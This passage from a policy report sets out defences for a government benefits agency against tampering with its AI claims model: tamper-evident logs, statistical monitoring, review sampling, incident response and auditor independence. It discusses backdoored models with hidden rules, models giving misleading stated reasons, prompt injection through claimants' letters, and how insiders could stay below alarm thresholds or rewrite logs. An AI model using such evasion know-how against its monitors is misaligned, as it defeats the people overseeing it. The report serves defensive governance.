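A withdrawal clause also can't bind a government that intervenes. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, as Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt. An agency with its own copy of a model could keep running it, if the law allowed, but an agency that relied on the hosted service would have to stop that day. The Department of War gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, even after declaring it a significant risk. The example agency should assume it would need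 about as long, and practise processing claims without the model before it has to.

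## Keep records that cannot be altered unnoticed

Someone who gets an improper change past an agency's reviewers will often want to alter the record of it. If one administrator can edit both the system prompt and the log of prompt changes, he can remove evidence before investigators see it. The agency has to record enough to reconstruct each decision and keep those records out of the control of the people whose work they document.

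### The record of one claim

For the injured man's claim, the entry would look like this:

| Field | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| Release identifier | The hash of the signed manifest |
| Input | A hash of his form and doctor's letter, and a reference to an encrypted copy |
| Retrieved documents | His earlier records and the benefit rules, exactly as the model received them |
| Output | The category, the stated reason and the confidence score |
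| Tool actions | Each action the model took, with its result |
| Human decision | Whether the caseworker followed the model, and why not if she didn't |
| User | The caseworker's own account, never a shared one |
| Time | When the claim arrived, the model answered and the caseworker decided |
| Later correction | A new entry that points back to this one |

If a tribunal reverses the decision ten weeks later, the agency adds a new entry and leaves the original unchanged. The original entry should also include the settings and the random seed, so that an auditor can rerun the claim on the reference copy.

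Changes, access and tests each need their own log. The change log records the exact text or files before and after each change, who approved it and when the release went live. The access log records who opened, copied or exported anything, including the logs. The test log records every run, including failed runs. Release identifiers connect these logs. If the change log shows that a new release replaced the old one everywhere at 13:50, but a claim from 14:05 has the old identifier, at least one server is running the wrong release.

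### The model's stated reasons

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. They do leave far more text than a busy official would, but a model's stated reason is another output of the same weights and may not match the computation that produced the category it assigned. A model with a hidden rule against one bank's customers could write "medical evidence incomplete" on each of their claims. The misleading explanations that peralice found in Claude Fable 5.2's runs show that the problem can arise without tampering.

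The reason is still worth keeping because auditors can test it. If the model wrote that a doctor's letter was missing, they can check the file. If the letter was missing, they can add one and run the claim again. The missing letter probably wasn't the deciding factor if the category stays the same. A change in category would show that the letter mattered, though something else may have mattered too.

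The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes a similar distinction for AI that analyses security logs. Its August 2026 guidance treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). For the claims system, the log is good evidence that the model gave a certain reason, but not that the reason was the cause.

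### A hash chain by hand

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash, so each hash depends on all the earlier records. A toy hash shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 3 and the new record by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Each record is the claim's number followed by a digit for its category, with 1 for fast approval, 2 for ordinary review and 3 for fraud investigation. For the first record, the previous hash is set to 0.

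| Claim | Category | Record | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast approval | 11 | (3 × 0) + (7 × 11) = 77 | 77 |
| 2 | Fraud investigation | 23 | (3 × 77) + (7 × 23) = 392 | 92 |
| 3 | Fast approval | 31 | (3 × 92) + (7 × 31) = 493 | 93 |
| 4 | Ordinary review | 42 | (3 × 93) + (7 × 42) = 573 | 73 |

Suppose a bribed clerk later changes claim 2 to fast approval, so that its record becomes 21. The calculation now gives 378, whose last two digits, 78, don't match the stored 92. He can replace the 92 with 78, but then claim 3 comes out as 51 instead of 93, and claim 4 as 47 instead of 73. If he rewrites all of these values, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final value, 73, can tell that he changed anything.

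The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a forger could easily adjust a second record until the final value was 73 again. A real 32-byte hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to do this if the hash function is sound.

### A Merkle tree by hand

A chain is slow to check if the man's lawyer wants proof that one record belongs to the log. For the first record of the month, she would need the hashes of the 599,999 records after it, about 19 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this by combining hashes in pairs. With the same four records and the same toy hash:

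1. Hash each record alone, with 0 as the previous value. This gives 77, 61, 17 and 94.
2. Combine the first pair: (3 × 77) + (7 × 61) = 658, or 58.
3. Combine the second pair: (3 × 17) + (7 × 94) = 709, or 9.
4. Combine the results: (3 × 58) + (7 × 9) = 237, or 37. This top value, called the root, covers all four records.

To prove that claim 2 is in the log, the agency gives the lawyer the record and two other values, 77 and 9. She hashes the record to get 61, combines it with 77 to get 58, and combines that with 9 to get 37. If 37 matches the root the agency published, the record is genuine. The altered record would give 47, then 60, then 43, and the proof would fail.

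Each level of the tree halves the number of values and adds one hash to the proof. A month's 600,000 records need 20 levels, because 19 can hold only 2¹⁹ = 524,288. A proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and doubling the log would add only one more hash. The lawyer learns nothing readable about other claimants, because the proof contains only hashes.

### What hashes miss

Banerjee and Aarne list "tamper-proof logging" among the defences for AI infrastructure. Strictly speaking, chains and trees make tampering evident, not impossible. They can reveal that a record has changed or disappeared, but they can't restore it. They also have gaps that the agency needs to close by other means:

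| Gap | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is false from the start | Compare it with payments, letters and decisions that caseworkers sign themselves | Systems that copy from the same false source will agree |
| An event never reaches the log | Number each claim on arrival, before the model receives it, and look for missing numbers | Someone avoids the intake system altogether |
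| Someone rewrites the log before any outsider has seen its latest hash | Send the hash to outside witnesses often, and write entries at once to storage that nobody can overwrite | Entries since the last hash remain exposed until storage secures them |
| The operator shows different logs to different people | Have the witnesses compare the hashes they received | All the witnesses collude |
| Someone destroys the log | Keep a second copy under another body's control | Both copies are lost |

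Frequent hashes require very little data. If the agency sends its witnesses one hash a day, an insider could rewrite as many as 20,000 claims before any witness could notice. With a hash every ten minutes, he could rewrite about 139 on average, and the witnesses would still receive less than five kilobytes a day. The witnesses could be an auditor, a court registry and a university, provided that none of them reports to the agency's leadership.

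False and missing entries are harder to find because the hashes will still be valid. The agency can find missing entries by comparing the log with the payment system. If the payment system shows 6,012 fast approvals on a day when the log contains 6,000, the 12 extra payments may come from a software fault or from someone bypassing the log. The payment system could also refuse to pay any claim without a valid proof from the log. To catch software that replaces the category after the model has answered, the agency can record the category when it leaves the model and again when it enters the caseworkers' queue.

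### How long agencies must keep logs

US civilian agencies follow OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), or M-26-14, which replaced the previous logging policy in May. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, unless another rule requires longer. The memo dropped the old policy's 30-month requirement, according to *M-26-14*, a guide by the software company Splunk. If auditors discovered a hidden rule 18 months after it began, the security logs from the first six months, when the example agency sorted 3.6 million claims, might no longer exist.

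OMB made the change because agencies were storing vast amounts of data without clear use. Congress's audit office had found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline to comply, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Storage cost is a reasonable objection to logging raw network traffic but a weak one to logging claims. At 50 kilobytes of text per claim, five years of entries would take 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one disk. The agency can leave the much larger scanned letters in its case system and log only their hashes.

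M-26-14 mainly concerns network intrusions. Its minimum requirements cover who performed an operation, what data they accessed, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges. They don't list a model's release, prompts or outputs. The memo's "Advanced" level includes regular hashing of logs. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days of CISA's August guidance, around the middle of 2027. It requires only three months of searchable logs, although the memo's baseline is six. The memo does not apply to national security systems, so it doesn't cover the targeting aid.

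Agencies have a separate duty under public-records law, which depends on how they use the material. The National Archives covers this in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August. Under the guidance, using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record. An output probably is one if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business, so the category that sent the man's claim to fraud investigation should qualify.

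An audit trail that the agency merely retains is not automatically a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. By then, an agency that treated the trail as disposable may have deleted the relevant part. The guidance also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have created the later record it fed into. An agency might argue that the model's category and reason were only steps towards the caseworker's decision and delete them as soon as she had made it, which would remove the evidence needed to show that the model had steered her. Records law also doesn't ensure that an old software release survives, because commercial software that the agency hasn't significantly modified is not a federal record.

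Each agency largely makes these judgements itself, so it should classify the full claim entry as a record from the start and get a retention schedule for it. Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. Caputo would go further and add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that courts review. The dossier would cover each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions, so a judge could see which version handled the man's claim and how the agency had tested it.

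The EU's AI Act sets similar minimum periods but specifies little about what logs must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, so it specifies none for a benefits system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose warrants it, but data-protection law can change the period. None of the three articles requires logs to be protected against alteration.

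Technical documentation must be kept much longer, for ten years according to the vendor Flux Point Studios. An auditor in 2032 might therefore find a full description of a 2028 system but no record of any decision it made.

### Standards for AI logs and agents' actions

Two draft standards would make the European duties more precise. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards committee CEN, defines traceability as being able to verify from the logs that the running system matched the version placed on the market, which would be hard without a release identifier in the log. The draft also requires providers whose systems could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a much better rule than a fixed six months for tampering that goes unnoticed for two years.

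The other draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists events that should trigger logging, including errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes. The agency should log every request and outcome, because a tampered decision may look too ordinary to set off any of the other triggers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that neither standard was final in June 2026, and the standards catalogue gives publication dates in mid-2027.

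There is even less agreement on how to record what AI agents do. Suppose an agent at the example agency closes the injured man's file. An ordinary log would show only that the agent's account closed it at 10:42. A draft hosted by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, proposes linking records of intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. The linked record might show that a caseworker asked for duplicate files to be closed, that one agent passed the job to another, and that the second agent had permission to close only duplicates but closed the man's file, which wasn't a duplicate. Investigators could then see where the action departed from the request.

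*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the agent's operator sign a record of each important action and that an independent custodian keep it. Before accepting a record, the custodian would check that the hash chain is intact, the times are in order and nothing is missing from the sequence. This separation addresses later rewriting and most omissions, but an operator can still sign a false record. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a log for agents, modelled on the existing public logs of website certificates. Both proposals come from companies, and these versions expired in October and November 2026, so an agency should borrow their ideas but not treat either as a standard.

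### Privacy, secrecy and suppliers that may not keep data

A complete log of benefit claims contains medical letters, bank details and family histories. A thief would value it, and so might an official looking for embarrassing facts about an opponent. Keeping less data reduces that danger but leaves auditors with less evidence.

The agency can avoid much of this conflict by storing the content separately from the proof. It encrypts each claim's content with a different key and puts only the hash of the encrypted file in the tree. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key and the stored content. The hash stays in place, so proofs for other claims still work. If a short field such as the category is hashed on its own, anyone could work out its value by hashing all three possibilities and comparing the results. The software should therefore add a long random number before hashing and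 store that number with the encrypted content. Staff also need a way to remove information that should never have entered the log. Emirdag's draft provides receipts for redactions, which would let a reader tell an authorised removal from tampering.

Military and intelligence agencies can keep the log on a classified network and give outside witnesses only the root. Witnesses cannot learn the log's contents from a root, but they could infer from a sudden run of new roots that an operation had begun. Agencies should therefore send roots on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened.

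Contracts can also prevent the supplier from keeping evidence. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which makes it hard for companies to notice misuse. The requirement protects claimants, since a supplier can't leak or train on data it has deleted. But if the agency keeps no records either, nobody can investigate a suspicious decision.

The agency doesn't need to give up zero retention to solve this. It can keep the records itself, under controls that no single office can override:

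- **A recording gateway.** Every request and answer passes through a server that the agency's records office runs. The model's administrators can add entries but can't change or delete them. The gateway can't see instructions that a hosted supplier adds on its own computers.
- **Signed receipts from the supplier.** With each answer, the supplier returns a signature covering the release identifier and the hashes of the request and answer. It can then delete the content, and the agency can later prove what the supplier sent. The supplier could still sign the wrong release identifier.
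- **Divided keys.** The agency stores the encrypted content, and the inspector general, the data-protection officer and a court each hold one share of the key. Any two shares open a record. An official can't browse claims alone, and one missing key holder can't block an investigation, although two who cooperate can abuse the arrangement.
- **A copy outside the agency.** The national archive or another independent body holds a second encrypted copy. A minister who orders the agency to delete its logs would then also have to persuade an institution that doesn't report to him.

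The example agency could combine all four. The records office should practise opening a few old claims each quarter, because a lost key or an unreadable file format can make a log useless even if nobody has tampered with it.

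## Watch the system in use and respond to suspected tampering

Tests can miss a backdoor, and its effects can go unnoticed in logs for years. Monitoring the system's real decisions gives the agency another chance to find it, because the tampering must change those decisions to benefit the attacker. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' difficulties from three NIST workshops and 87 papers. Participants reported missing baselines, no agreed alarm thresholds and no clear plan for responding to alarms.

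### A monitoring routine

| Measure | What to check | What it could reveal | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates | Each day, the share of claims in each category, by region and type of benefit | A new rule against one kind of claim | A factory closure or a change in the law |
| Unusual advantage | Each week, approvals by bank, clinic, employer and landlord | A hidden preference | A clinic that treats the most seriously ill |
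| Disagreement | How often caseworkers overrule the model, by category and office | Bad recommendations, or caseworkers who have stopped checking | New staff |
| Tool actions | Every attempt to do something outside the approved list | An intruder, or a model following hidden instructions | A faulty software update |
| Complaints and appeals | Their number, subject and success rate | Wrongful refusals | A confusing letter |
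| Random case review | A sample of all decisions, decided again from the file | Faults that the other measures miss | Ordinary misjudgements |

Monitoring tool actions doesn't require a statistical threshold. If the claims model has permission only to read files, a single attempt to change one is reason to investigate. Complaints are much less reliable. They may expose a hidden rule against one group of claimants, but not a fraud ring's fast approvals, because people who wrongly receive money rarely complain.

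Comparing this month with last month reveals only what has changed. If the release contained a hidden preference from the start, so does the agency's baseline. The check for unusual advantage is therefore especially important, because it compares people and organisations with each other as well as with their own past.

Someone other than the model's administrators should run these checks. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, a set of methods for detecting and blocking harmful actions by a model that nobody fully trusts.

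### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose the example system normally sends 30% of its 20,000 daily claims, or 6,000, to fast approval. If this number varied only by chance, its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, would be √(20,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 65 claims. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the number is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 29% or above 31% of claims.

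Real caseloads vary much more than that. More people apply after a holiday, and a factory closure can bring in hundreds of similar claims at once. If the true daily variation is three times what chance would produce, the alarm will sound on about one day in three, and staff will soon ignore it.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes a correction for this problem. The agency expresses each day's rate as a number of standard deviations from the average, finds the average difference between one day and the next, and divides that difference by 1.128. If the average difference is 3.4, the result is about 3, so the limits should be three times as wide. The alarm would then sound if the rate fell below about 27% or rose above about 33%.

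The wider limits have a cost. Someone could add 200 fast approvals a day without setting off the alarm, and no limit on the overall rate would reveal 40 altered decisions a month. Smaller groups give a better chance of detection, especially if the agency adds up small excesses over time. This method is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For a bank whose customers normally receive 90 fast approvals from 300 claims a day, it could work like this:

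1. Start at zero.
2. Each day, add the number of fast approvals and subtract 95, which is the expected 90 plus an allowance of 5.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Sound an alarm when the total reaches 40.

If a hidden rule adds ten approvals a day, the alarm will sound after about nine days on average. Chance variation alone would cause a false alarm for one bank about once every eight or nine years. But an agency that watches 500 such groups would have more than one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold from 40 to 57 would reduce the agency's false alarms to about four a year and delay detection by only about three days.

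The agency should estimate how many false alarms its staff can investigate properly, then choose thresholds that produce about that many in total across all groups. It should then add simulated tampering to old data to see what the alarms would miss. It should keep the thresholds confidential, since an attacker who knows them can stay just below them.

An alarm that works as designed can still have an innocent cause. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a CUSUM study of deaths among the patients of 1,009 British family doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Harold Shipman, who had murdered at least 215 patients. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. A similar analysis suggested that Shipman was detectable in theory by the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody had the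 necessary data at the time.

England has had a national alarm system for hospital deaths since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the regulator had investigated. Hospitals found care that they could improve in 69% of cases, although a close reading of patient files might find something to improve even without an alert. Faulty data coding alone explained another 14%. Warning letters went out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold. The example agency would sort 2.1 million claims in that time, so its alarms should go to a named officer the same day.

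That officer should check the data first, as *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* recommends, because a duplicated file can look like a surge in approvals. The officer should then check whether the caseload has changed recently and review the change log. If none of these explains the alarm, the officer should treat tampering as a serious possibility.

Newer methods can also monitor text, such as the reasons the model gives for its decisions. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a program repeatedly bets on how new text will differ from a reference sample and revises its guess as text arrives. Sustained winnings are evidence of a change. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this method found changes faster than monitors that looked for a fixed kind of difference,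 with the same rate of false alarms. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only when performance becomes substantially worse. Staff would get fewer alarms about harmless changes, but the monitor could miss rare tampering, which barely affects average performance.

### How many decisions to review

Suppose someone altered 40 of the month's 600,000 decisions, and the agency reviews a random 1%, or 6,000. Each altered decision has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 40 are left out is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the review has about a 33% chance of including at least one.

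For a 95% chance, the agency needs a share *f* such that (1 − *f*)⁴⁰ = 0.05. So *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%, which is roughly 43,000 cases a month. If the agency kept to 1% and the attacker continued at the same rate, the agency would need eight months to reach a 95% chance, and by then 320 decisions would be wrong.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every altered decision they see. If they recognise only a share *r*, the agency has to replace *f* with *f* × *r* in the calculation:

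| Altered cases that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding one in a random 1% | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 43,000 |
| Four in five | 27% | 54,000 |
| Half | 18% | 87,000 |
| One in five | 8% | 216,000 |

Reviewers who see the model's answer first may do very badly when that answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Benefit claims differ from mammograms, but the danger is similar, so reviewers should decide each sampled claim from the file before they see the model's category or reason.

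Reviewers who find a wrong decision also may not know whether tampering caused it. If 2% of decisions are wrong for ordinary reasons, a sample of 6,000 will contain about 120 such errors and, on average, fewer than one altered case. Reviewers should record who gained from each error so that analysts can look for a name or bank that recurs.

Existing reviews of benefit decisions are far too small for this purpose. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how states investigate random samples of unemployment claims every week. Most states examine 480 paid claims a year, and the ten smallest examine 360. Each state also examines 150 denials of each of three kinds. These samples are reasonable for estimating error rates, which is the programme's aim. But if the example agency reviewed 480 random decisions a year while someone altered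 40 a month, it would have about a 3% chance of reviewing even one altered decision in a year.

Targeted sampling helps when the agency has a good idea of where an attacker would act. Suppose analysts pick out 12,000 fast approvals a month for claimants who recently changed bank accounts. If all 40 altered decisions are among them, reviewing about 870 cases gives a 95% chance of including at least one. If only half are, staff need to review about 1,700 for the same chance. If none are, targeted review won't find any, however many cases staff read.

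An agency that can review 6,000 decisions a month should therefore divide them between targeted and random reviews. With 1,700 targeted and 4,300 random reviews, the random ones have a 25% chance of including an altered decision, compared with 33% if all 6,000 were random. The benefit of the targeted reviews far outweighs that small loss if the analysts' guess about where to look is even half right. The analysts should vary the target from month to month, because an insider who learns it can avoid it.

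### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it presented as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is by one of its scientists. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement, to guardrails, the filters and rules that are supposed to block forbidden requests. He makes three main assumptions:

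- The attacker works only through prompts. The theorem does not cover altered weights.
- The guardrails act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
- Prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces another.

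The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
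4. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. For large *n*, it is shorter than *n*.
5. A program shorter than *n* would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

The theorem doesn't by itself establish Vassilev's conclusion, which NIST repeats, that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it, and the theorem would still apply to its checker.

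A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but it is weaker. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, the statement in step 1 is false, and the checker's failure to verify it counts as a success in the proof.

The policy advice is sensible anyway, because it has better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, limit the damage when an attack succeeds and recover quickly. The paper, however, says only that updating guardrails with rules against newly discovered prompts "may be effective".

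For the example agency, this advice applies most directly to claimants' letters that contain hidden instructions. Staff should keep collecting these letters and updating the filters. An insider could also use any update to tamper with the system, so each one has to go through the normal change procedure.

### The response to suspected tampering

The duty officer who handles emergency changes should be able to stop the system without permission from anyone who may be a suspect. The response then has six steps:

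1. Preserve the evidence. An investigator from outside the team that runs the system copies the weights, system prompt, settings, connected data and logs, and records their hashes. Staff halt scheduled deletion, ask the supplier to do the same, and disconnect suspect servers without switching them off, because a restart would erase their memory.
2. Suspend or restrict the system. A file that doesn't match its approved hash justifies stopping the model immediately. A statistical alarm may justify only sending the affected kind of claim to caseworkers.
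3. Switch to a verified release or to human processing.
4. Identify the decisions that the tampering could have affected.
5. Notify the people affected and the relevant authorities.
6. Correct the harm.

If the model is still hurting people, the first two steps should happen together. Staff should not delay a restriction for a day to make a perfect copy, but they should make a copy before reinstalling the software.

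Stopping the model will delay claims. If caseworkers can sort 5,000 claims a day without it, the backlog will grow by 15,000 a day, and a ten-day suspension will leave 150,000 people waiting. The agency should decide beforehand what order to handle claims in, starting with people who have no other income. It could also make small emergency payments to people whose claims it can't reach in time.

### Why an earlier release may share the fault

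Rolling back to the previous release is quick, but it removes only tampering introduced after that release. Two versions trained from the same poisoned base model may both contain the backdoor, even if their hashes and signatures are valid.

| Where the tampering entered | Whether the previous release shares it |
|---|---|
| The current system prompt or settings | No, unless someone altered the older ones too |
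| The supplier's latest fine-tuning | Probably not |
| The base model's training data | Probably, if both releases use that base model |
| Claimants' records | Yes, if both releases read the same database |
| A bribed approver or stolen signing key | Possibly, for any release approved since then |

Before switching to an older release, the agency should run the suspicious claims through it on an isolated machine. If the same strange decisions appear, the older release probably shares the fault. If they don't, the result is reassuring only about those claims, because the older release may respond to a different trigger. When investigators don't know how the attacker got in, it is safer to have people handle decisions that could do serious harm. A model from another supplier may also help, provided it is built on a different base model and doesn't use the same corrupted records.

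### Finding and correcting past decisions

The search should go back to the last date on which the agency has good evidence that the system was sound, which may be long before the alarm. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding model that nobody discovers for nine months, after which all the software it helped write is suspect. The example agency would handle 5.4 million claims in that time.

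The agency can run all the claims through a model it has good reason to trust and compare the results. But if two sound models disagree on 4% of claims, the comparison will produce about 216,000 disagreements. At 40 altered decisions a month, only 360 of those would come from tampering over nine months. Fifty caseworkers who each review 20 files a day would need about 216 working days to read all the disputed files.

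Investigators should first look for what the confirmed cases have in common, such as a bank account or an odd phrase in a letter. If they find the trigger, they can search the logs for it in minutes. If they don't, caseworkers should review refusals and fraud investigations first, where a wrong decision may still be hurting someone.

The agency should immediately tell its inspector general and, if it suspects a crime, the police. Privacy and security laws may require other reports within fixed periods. The agency should also warn the supplier and other agencies that use the same model, unless investigators suspect the supplier's staff, in which case the police may need to decide whom to contact. NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon after. It is often unclear where to send such warnings. One participant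 in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats, but a benefits agency would need access too.

Claimants need a letter that identifies the suspect decision, explains what may have gone wrong and sets out what the agency will do next. The agency may have to delay these letters briefly to avoid alerting a suspect, but it should set a limit, say two weeks, and let only an independent official extend it. It should not wait until it can prove who did the tampering, because if the injured man lost his income to a bad decision, he needs the money whether a foreign state or a software fault caused it.

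The agency should reopen affected refusals instead of expecting people to appeal. Besides back payment, it should consider compensation for rent arrears, debts and other losses caused by the refusals. It should recover money from people who took part in the fraud, but someone who made an honest claim and received too much may not know that anything went wrong.

Altered decisions can also keep doing harm after the agency corrects its own files. If the model wrongly sent the man's claim to fraud investigation, the agency has to withdraw that suspicion from every police force, bank or public body that received it. It must also remove altered decisions from any archive it uses to train models, or the next release may learn the attacker's rule from them.

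## Choose auditors who are independent and can see enough

A check can fail because the person who runs it answers to the person who tampered with the system. The example agency's testers could easily report a clerk who sells fast approvals, but they would risk their jobs by accusing the minister who sets their budget. Because no auditor is independent of everybody, an agency whose system needs strict checks should list the people who might tamper with it and make sure that, for each person, at least one auditor has nothing to fear from them. These auditors also need enough access, because an outsider who can only submit test claims may miss the tampering.

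### Who can audit whom

| Auditor | Who appoints and pays it | What it may see | Whom it tells | Whose misconduct it is poorly placed to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's testers | The supplier | Weights, training data, staff | The supplier's executives | Those executives |
| Agency's testers | The agency | The live system, and whatever the contract allows | The agency's managers | Those managers and the minister |
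| Inspectors general | In large US agencies, the president with the Senate's consent; Congress funds them | The agency's records, and a supplier's by subpoena | The agency's head and Congress | The president |
| National evaluation bodies | The executive | Mostly what developers agree to share | Other agencies, the developer and sometimes the public | The executive |
| Legislative auditors | In the US, the president nominates the head after a congressional commission recommends candidates; Congress pays | Agencies' records, with gaps for intelligence work | Congress and usually the public | Leaders of the majority in Congress |
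| Courts | For US federal courts, the president and Senate appoint judges, and Congress pays | What the parties file or the judge orders them to produce | The parties and the public | Anyone whose victims don't know they have a case |
| Private auditors | Usually the company they audit | What the contract allows | The client, and others if the contract permits | The client |

Auditors are usually weakest against whoever appoints or pays them. US inspectors general have broad powers to demand records, but in January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Inspectors general are therefore a poor choice for investigating the White House, though still a good one for investigating a bribed administrator.

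Judges are harder to dismiss, but they see only the disputes that someone brings to court. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the judge who ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 found the government's measures "illegal and baseless". Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it, but the injured man would have no reason to sue over a hidden rule he had never heard of.

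Caputo wants courts to rely more on auditors, under a standard he calls "deference to audit". Judges would defer less to an agency's expertise and instead check that it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to commission audits, but also to commission ones that are easy to pass, unless the standards covered who chose and paid the auditor.

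For private auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The example agency's inspector general could choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee, with no veto for the supplier or the office that runs the claims system.

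### What the US government tests

The main federal programme for testing frontier models checks for dangerous abilities, not tampering. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which the president signed on 2 June. The order tells agencies to build classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners".

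The order does not mention backdoors, secret loyalties or poisoned data. A model that secretly favoured one company could get the same score for hacking as a clean one.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline and that its tests are cybersecurity assessments. The White House did not publish the framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an unnamed official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

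Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks. It argued that without these records, independent evaluators can't know whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face breach.

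The government sent 132 pages by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them as revealing the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

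According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index of those records lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government's grounds for withholding them include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August, although part of the document may be classified. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

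NIST also tests models, through a platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's July road map (2026) describes running volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, according to NIST's *AITE FAQ*. These tasks measure performance, but the sealed design would suit the example agency's secret test set.

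| Arrangement | What it examines | Does it test for tampering? |
|---|---|---|
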